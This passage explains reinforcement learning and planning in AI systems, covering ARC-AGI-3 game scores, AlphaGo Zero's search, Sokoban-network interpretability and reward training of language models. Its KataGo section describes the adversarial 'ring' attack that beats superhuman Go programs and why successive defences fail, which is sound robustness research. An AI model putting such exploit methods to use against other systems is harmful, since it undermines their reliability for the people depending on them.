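These agents learned by trial and error only during training. Researchers then froze the networks and tested them, so an agent that ran past a coin in one level learned nothing from it for the next. Freezing the networks isolates what the agents learned in training, but it also means that the tests compare agents that can no longer learn with rats and people who are still learning.

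A frozen network can still learn within an attempt if it has a memory. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in 2016 in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network on a series of problems in which it repeatedly chose between two options, each of which paid out with some probability. The probabilities changed with each new problem, so the network could not simply learn that the left option was better. At each step it received its previous choice and the resulting reward, and its internal activity carried information forward from earlier steps. After training, the researchers fixed all the connection strengths and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and then settled on the one that paid more, about as efficiently as methods mathematicians had designed for the purpose.

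The network learned in two ways. During training, reward slowly changed its connections until it had a good way of exploring. On each new problem, it explored in that way to find out which option was rewarded, and only its activity changed. A failure on the first try could affect the second within seconds without changing the policy in the technical sense, because the policy already specified how to respond to failures.

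Wang and colleagues also gave such a network a version of the two-step task, which psychologists later presented as a game about spaceships. They had trained the network with a model-free method, yet its choices within the game followed the model-based pattern. Akam's warning that learned rules can mimic this pattern applies here too. Still, knowing which method trained a system is not enough to tell how it chooses.

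Large language models, which write text by predicting what comes next, can learn within an attempt in a similar way. A model's earlier moves and their results stay in the text it is processing, or in notes it has made, and can change what it does next even though its connections stay fixed. To test this ability, researchers need problems whose solutions the model cannot have learned in training.

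### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 for this kind of test. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers limited the knowledge a player needs to things like objects, simple geometry and basic physics. They allowed no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so experienced players can't rely on conventions from other games, such as coins being worth collecting.

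Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random, and generally rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed introductory levels to be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 attempts. The public can access 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 110 others private for testing and deliberately made them harder and different in kind.

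The designers had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the score for a completed level $\ell$ as

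$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the number of actions the AI took. The human benchmark, $h_\ell$, is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two values if the number of players is even. If the benchmark is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent for the level, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores 0. The limit of 115 per cent stops an unusually short solution from distorting the average.

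Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. If a game has $n$ levels and the AI finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + k}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n},\ \frac{1S_1 + 2S_2 + \cdots + nS_n}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n}\right)$$

Suppose an AI matches the human benchmark on the first two of a game's five levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25 per cent. The first term in the formula limits that score to 6/15, or 40 per cent, however efficiently the AI plays those three levels. The total score is the average over all games.

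Only actions in the game count, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves. A player therefore scores well by learning a lot from each trial. DQN would score terribly even if it eventually learned every game perfectly, because it would need millions of actions to do so.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 per cent, on the private games that the foundation uses for outside models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just within this limit would have scored 4 per cent, so these models must have left most levels unfinished.

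Eight months earlier, the foundation had held a trial competition with three hidden games. The winning program, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and concentrated on those. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. It still relied on luck to find a winning combination, but wasted fewer actions than random play. Even this crude trial and error could make some progress in the easier preview games.

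Researchers disagreed about why the language models scored so low. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested whether the pictures were the cause by turning five of the public games into similar puzzles in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The foundation had argued that models could read the grids well enough, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers at Duke University gave it a purpose-built harness, the software that connects a model to a game. On another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. Both results involve public games, and the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, so neither shows how much of the difficulty was visual. But they do show that the low scores were partly due to how the models were connected to the games.

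The standard setup is deliberately plain. The foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* adds that models have no information about how the foundation will score them and cannot see their scores. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it has written. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

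In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent in the standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). For the same month, ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent.

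Memory explains much of the difference between the setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its best result in the standard setup, where it could reason freely but lost everything it hadn't written down. A person who forgot the last few minutes after every move, and had only a notepad, would also waste actions relearning things. The article's headline is overstated, however, because the harness gives the model its own earlier work and doesn't contain the rules of the games.

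GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize attributes this to how it worked out each game's rules and wrote them down as a compact model. It invented a shorthand for the state of play and for what each control did, and used this shorthand to plan its moves. In a game where random play would almost never win, a player cannot win in so few actions by luck. It also cannot be repeating a sequence of actions that earned a reward in training, because it had not encountered the game before. It faced a problem in Duncker's sense, and it found out how to win by acting and drawing conclusions from the results.

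The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agreed that this was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the robustness of the ability the key question. Keeping the games private prevents a company from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of games in the same style. The foundation suspected that something like this had happened with its two earlier tests, which used still pictures, partly because a Google model used the tests' numerical code for colours that nobody had mentioned. A model with such training would have done some of its trial and error beforehand, as Wang's network did when it learned how to explore. It would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it copes with problems of a different kind.

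Specialised systems have improved as well. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source program that runs without an internet connection. Its builders knew what sort of games to expect, so they deserve some of the credit for its success, as Michie did for that of his matchboxes. The general-purpose models had much less help of this sort, but they had learned from vast amounts of human writing before any reward training began. An ARC-AGI-3 score cannot show how much of their performance comes from that writing and how much from the rewards.

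## Planning in programs that learned Go and Sokoban

GPT-6 Astra wrote notes while it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games, so people could read its plans, but programs that play board games leave no notes. The planning in the Go program AlphaGo Zero is still easy to find, because its engineers wrote a procedure that tries out moves before the program makes one. Nobody wrote such a procedure for the programs that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, so researchers had to look for planning among the numbers inside the programs' neural networks.

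### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017, giving it the rules and a search procedure but no human games.

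The program has a single neural network that takes in the current position and the moves that led to it. The network produces a probability for every possible move and a value $v$ between −1 (a certain loss for the player whose turn it is) and 1 (a certain win).

Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds altogether. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play on an imaginary board. At each position $s$ along the way, it takes the move $a$ with the largest value of

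$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The term $U$ is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The simulation continues until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

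Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.2, and $U$ is exactly $P/(1+N)$. Both averages start at 0, so the first simulation tries A. If the position after A has a value of −0.3, A's total falls to −0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0. B's total is still 0.2, so the next simulation tries B. If simulations through B keep returning high values, most of the later ones will go through it too. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through B, it might play B with a probability of 75 per cent.

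The program plays both sides of the game in this way. At the end, the rules determine the winner, and the program goes back over the positions and adjusts the network's connection strengths, $\theta$, to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The result $z$ is 1 if the player to move in that position later won and −1 if that player lost, so the first term moves the predicted value towards the actual result. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, match the search's, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In the example, training raises the network's probability for B from 20 per cent towards 75. The third term keeps the connection strengths from growing too large.

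Search and training then improve each other. The next time a similar position comes up, the network suggests B from the start, so the search can use its simulations to explore what happens after B. This produces better moves for the network to imitate. The results of finished games also correct the values that the search relies on. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, call the program its own teacher, which is fair because the network receives a recommended move for every position, as in supervised learning, but from the program's own search instead of an expert.

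Self-play also avoids the long wait for a first reward that held up the learner in the corridor. AlphaGo Zero began with random connection strengths and played at random, but every game of Go has a winner, so even its first games gave one side a reward.

### With and without search

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against earlier programs, allowing each five seconds a move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75 per cent of games.

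| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the program plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. It still plays nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which did search. The network had evidently learned much of what the search found during training, so the program could use it without looking ahead. In a similar way, a person's problem becomes a task with practice.

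The search nevertheless adds 2,130 points. Taken literally, a gap of that size means odds of more than 100,000 to one that the network with search would beat the same network without it. Nobody can measure such odds directly, so the exact figure means little, but search clearly makes the network much stronger.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting from random play, so trial and error had found good moves that experts didn't play.

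AlphaGo Zero compares the predicted consequences of possible moves before it acts, but because engineers programmed it to. In Simon and Newell's terms, the engineers supplied the problem space, the operators and a method of searching. From reward, the program learned the heuristics that guide the search and evaluate positions. It learned a much larger share of what it needed than Michie's matchboxes did, since judging positions is most of the difficulty of Go. But AlphaGo Zero can't show whether learning from reward could produce the search itself.

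### A circle that KataGo could not see

Beginners at Go soon learn the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, long after it had mastered subtler parts of the game. This was an early sign that such a program can play very well and still lack skills that any person of similar strength would have.

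Wang, Gleave and colleagues later found a much worse gap in KataGo, a free program that David Wu developed using the same kind of self-play and search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker.

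The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker otherwise plays terribly and loses to amateurs.

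More search reduced the attacker's success but did not end it. When KataGo searched a million positions per move, it lost 82 per cent of 50 games. With ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent. This is probably because the search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the lines of play that lead to its capture look harmless, and the search tends not to follow them to the end. It finds the capture only a few moves ahead, when it is too late to prevent it.

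Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with nine extra stones would practically never lose.

Without the trick, even the best human player needs a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it two games to one. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started with two extra stones, worth a lead of about 18 points, and had five hours for his moves in the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each.

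### Repairs that hold until the next attack

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022. They started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where the trap was already under way. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original attacker. But when researchers trained the attacker further against a KataGo network from December 2023, it started winning again. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attacker won 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move and 27 per cent when it searched 65,536.

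Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in this way, each time training a new attacker against the repaired program. One defence was KataGo's own practice with trap positions, in a later network. Another was an arms race, in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the last, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All three programs searched 65,536 positions a move:

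| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice with trap positions (May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

These attackers all used some version of the ring, with differences in details such as its size or the shape of the stones inside it. A person can defend against any of these versions in the same way, but the repaired networks had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning what the rings had in common.

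The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defender. The attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known, fixed attack takes little computing power, but a determined opponent will change its attack.

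Combining different kinds of network layers may help more. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, combined KataGo's kind of layers with transformer layers and played 720 games against the original attacker, all from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker won 23.91 per cent of these games, compared with 70.44 per cent against a conventional network. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues examined also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it. They had also trained both networks on human games, so the result is little evidence about self-play. KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, which is encouraging but doesn't test the ring.

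The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so the original type of network can't be the whole cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points to the practice games. Programs that play themselves seldom form rings, and what they learn about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to rings well enough. The possible rings also vary widely. An attacker who finds one or two that work doesn't need to look for others, so each repair leaves many more to find.

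The ring is therefore unlike the problems on which KataGo was rewarded, although it occurs in the same game. Good search did not make up for this difference. KataGo's network was also not updated during these matches, so it could keep losing in the same way.

### A puzzle in which mistakes are permanent

Sokoban takes place in a small warehouse seen from above. In the version researchers usually use, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free, but the player can't pull boxes.

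Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, since the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so if there is no target along that wall, the puzzle is lost. The game doesn't stop when this happens, and nothing on the board marks the fatal push, so the player may go on pushing other boxes for a long time. One thoughtless push can therefore make every later action useless, whereas a cat in one of Thorndike's puzzle boxes could claw at the wrong thing for ten minutes and still get out.

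Computer scientists have also shown that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network, the DRC (deep repeated convolutional LSTM), that learned to play Sokoban very well from reward alone. It is model-free, since it has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Yet it plays Sokoban better than MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learns a model of the game and searches with it. The DRC also solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move, whereas a stored table of values would recommend the same move regardless of the time available. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showing the network the opening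 position ten times raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7 per cent.

Behaviour of this kind suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce it too. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the inside of such an agent they had trained on 250 million steps of play. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions, so it doesn't rule out model-free agents.

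### Reading the plan

The agent's memory has three layers, each a grid laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would record for each square the direction in which it would next push a box off that square and the direction from which it would next step onto it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never.

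They looked for these answers with probes, very simple programs for reading information from a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer $k$, a probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the square's list of 32, $g$, adds the products to get a score, $w_k \cdot g$, and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 puzzles that the agent had played and tested them on 1,000 others.

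The probes predicted the agent's future pushes and steps far better than similar probes given only the board. The comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the solution itself, and its accuracy would then reveal nothing about the agent. With only 160 weights and input from a single square, these probes could hardly do that. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a piece missing.

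The information was therefore present in the agent's memory, often many moves ahead, but information can be present without having any effect. For example, a doctor can read a person's age from an X-ray, even though that information has no effect on the bones.

### Making it wait

In 1,000 puzzles, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra memory updates while the board stayed the same. Over those updates, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

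On its own, this might mean only that the agent was settling on a decision, good or bad, but two observations suggest that the decision was improving. In some puzzles, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route for a box, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the agent swapped the targets it had assigned to two boxes. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with clearer arrows solved more additional puzzles when they had to wait.

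### Changing the plan

The strongest evidence comes from editing the agent's memory. Bush and colleagues built puzzles in which a short and a long route both led to a solution, and in which the agent normally took the short one. To make the agent plan as if the answer for a square were $k$, they added the probe's own weights to the numbers stored there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This edit always raises the probe's score for that answer, because $w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k\rVert^2$ and the last term is positive. But if the agent didn't use the information the probe detects, the edit would raise the score and still leave the agent on the short route.

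The researchers wrote "never" into squares on the short route and a direction into the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In some puzzles the agent had two routes to walk, and in others it had two routes along which to push a box. For comparison, the researchers made edits of about the same size using random weights.

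| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's route worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely, presumably because any large disturbance can knock the agent off its usual path. Random disturbance almost never made the agent push a box the long way round and still finish the puzzle, so the box results at the third layer are more convincing, even though the edits succeeded less often there.

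Bush and colleagues wrote in only the start of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows followed the whole new route within a few moves. A simple tendency to turn towards active places, which might explain the redirected mouse's behaviour in the maze, would not be enough to get a box around several corners to a target.

### Searching from both ends

The arrows also suggest how the agent finds its routes. Some chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and others grow backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work. If there are three options at every step and the solution is ten steps long, a search from one end may have to look at 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two searches of five steps each involve only 2 × 3⁵, or 486. AlphaGo Zero can't use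 this method, because a game of Go has no single known end position to work back from.

Bush and colleagues inferred the method by watching the arrows, while Taufeeque and colleagues traced the connections that produce it, in a separately trained network of the same type. Taufeeque and colleagues found they didn't need probes. Of the 96 grids of numbers in the network's memory, 59 hold parts of routes, and they call these 59 grids path channels. Many of them stand for a single direction, so a high number at a square in a "right" grid means that a box there will go right.

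The network builds a route in several steps:

1. When the puzzle appears, connections from the picture of the board mark a few squares beside each box and each target.

2. At each update, other connections copy the marks one or more squares further along, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.

3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections copy these back along a route that has run into a dead end and so erase it, which lets an alternative grow in its place.

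4. Where two routes would take a box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a puzzle with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. They also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. When they multiplied the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board.

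These connections encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction and that it can't go through a wall. This knowledge is part of a model of the game, and it came from reward training. Here too, "model-free" describes the training and not how the trained system chooses its moves.

### How far the two studies disagree

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise probes because a probe gives weight to anything that helps it to predict, including numbers that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. They compared editing by probe with editing the network's path channels, trying in each case to change the network's next action. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and editing by probe in 20.7 per cent. For box movements, the figures were close, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. Their statement that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation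 is therefore too strong, particularly given how well Bush and colleagues' edits worked. The circuit analysis gives a more exact account of the same plans and supports the main conclusion.

It also shows that the network evaluates its plans oddly. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a good planner should prefer short routes. The agent generally does, although its path channels don't track a route's length, because the network finishes planning short routes first. Suppose a chain grows by one square from each end at every update. A route of six squares is complete after three updates and begins to suppress competing routes, while a route of 12 squares needs six updates. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

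AlphaGo Zero scores each possible future and compares the scores, whereas the Sokoban network checks whether a route gets through and mostly takes the first that does. This still meets Bush and colleagues' definition, since the network drops a route when it predicts an obstacle, but it is a cruder evaluation than "planning" may suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The circuit is good evidence for the internal search, but whether the network also has a goal depends on what counts as having one.

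### What the architecture contributed

Guez and colleagues did not program the search, but they chose a network well suited to learning it. Its memory is a grid matching the board, its connections link neighbouring squares in the same way everywhere, and it updates this memory several times before each move. This design suits Sokoban because what happens to a box depends only on the squares around it. A network without memory that passed its input through a few layers once would have much less opportunity to extend a route step by step.

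Planning may not require the special design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version of the agent without the extra updates, and in a more ordinary deep network that also learned Sokoban. They also found it in an agent of the original type that played Mini PacMan, another game on a grid. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of looking ahead in a network that plays chess. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run.

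These are only a few games, all played on small boards with fixed rules and nothing hidden from the player. The researchers could also guess in advance what a plan would look like, since a route on a grid is naturally drawn as arrows. Plans would be much harder to find in a setting where nobody knows what form they might take, and failing to find any would not show that the agent had none. In CoinRun, an agent could earn the reward by just going right. That sort of shortcut leads to failure in Sokoban, which may be why planning developed there. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

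## Language models rewarded for correct answers

The Sokoban networks got their skill from reward and a helpful design. Language models also learn from human writing in pretraining, and their ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of reward. In mathematics and programming, researchers can test the same model before and after reward training, but they disagree about what the comparison shows. The earlier version, called a base model, has only learned to predict text, but it can already continue many mathematical questions with a plausible solution.

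### Four answers to one question

For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and each action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes a complete solution. A program then compares the final answer with the known one or, for coding problems, runs the code on test cases. A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and nobody grades the steps in between. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

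Most of them use a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and the method compares each solution's reward, $r_i$, with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here, std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. Training makes the tokens in a solution more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's average reward is the baseline, so the method needs no separate estimate of how hard the problem is.

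Suppose the model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and writes four solutions, one of which is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 420 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been right, each correct solution would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the unusual result always has the largest effect. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the method gives no direct credit to individual steps, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more likely too, at least until they appear in enough failed solutions.

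If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, as in the long corridor. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all four are right, so the model can learn only from problems it sometimes but not always solves. A model that picked tokens at random would never write a correct solution, so reward training could not begin without pretraining.

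How much a model learns from a hard problem depends on how often it happens to solve it. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000, that falls to about 0.16 per cent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked places. It wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps.

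Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its average score rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question several times and the researchers took its most common answer.

The solutions also grew much longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often. Guo and colleagues present this as the model developing strategies that nobody had taught it. When they doubled the maximum length of a solution late in training, the model's scores jumped, so part of the improvement came from having more room to write. The model also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which the rewards for correctness and layout did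 not discourage.

The model went through its training questions only 1.6 times on average, so it would almost certainly have learned nothing from a question it could solve once in 10,000 attempts, unless practice on other questions had first made success more likely. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models have substantial potential for reasoning, which hard questions and reliable marking can bring out. Their AIME scores don't show how much ability the base model already had. The average could have risen because the model solved problems it couldn't solve before, or because it became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

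### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

To separate these possibilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

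$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves in 1 per cent of attempts adds almost nothing to the pass@1 score, but the model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 6 per cent, but its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent because it would almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent and reduces its success rate on B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

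Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen and Llama families with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Reward-trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. The researchers also trained a Qwen model with seven billion connection strengths on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on, both on those problems and on 821 others:

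| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 training steps, the model kept improving on the problems it was trained on, but its single-attempt score on other problems hardly rose. It also became able to solve a narrower range of problems when given many attempts.

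Individual problems show the same pattern. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 at least once, and its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, though the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed. Lack of variety explains some of the loss, since a trained model tends to repeat similar solutions. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices as random as the base model's, it still fell behind at large $k$.

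They also tested a model that had learned by imitating long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a successor of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This supervised learning raised the model's score at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect when a model acquires new abilities.

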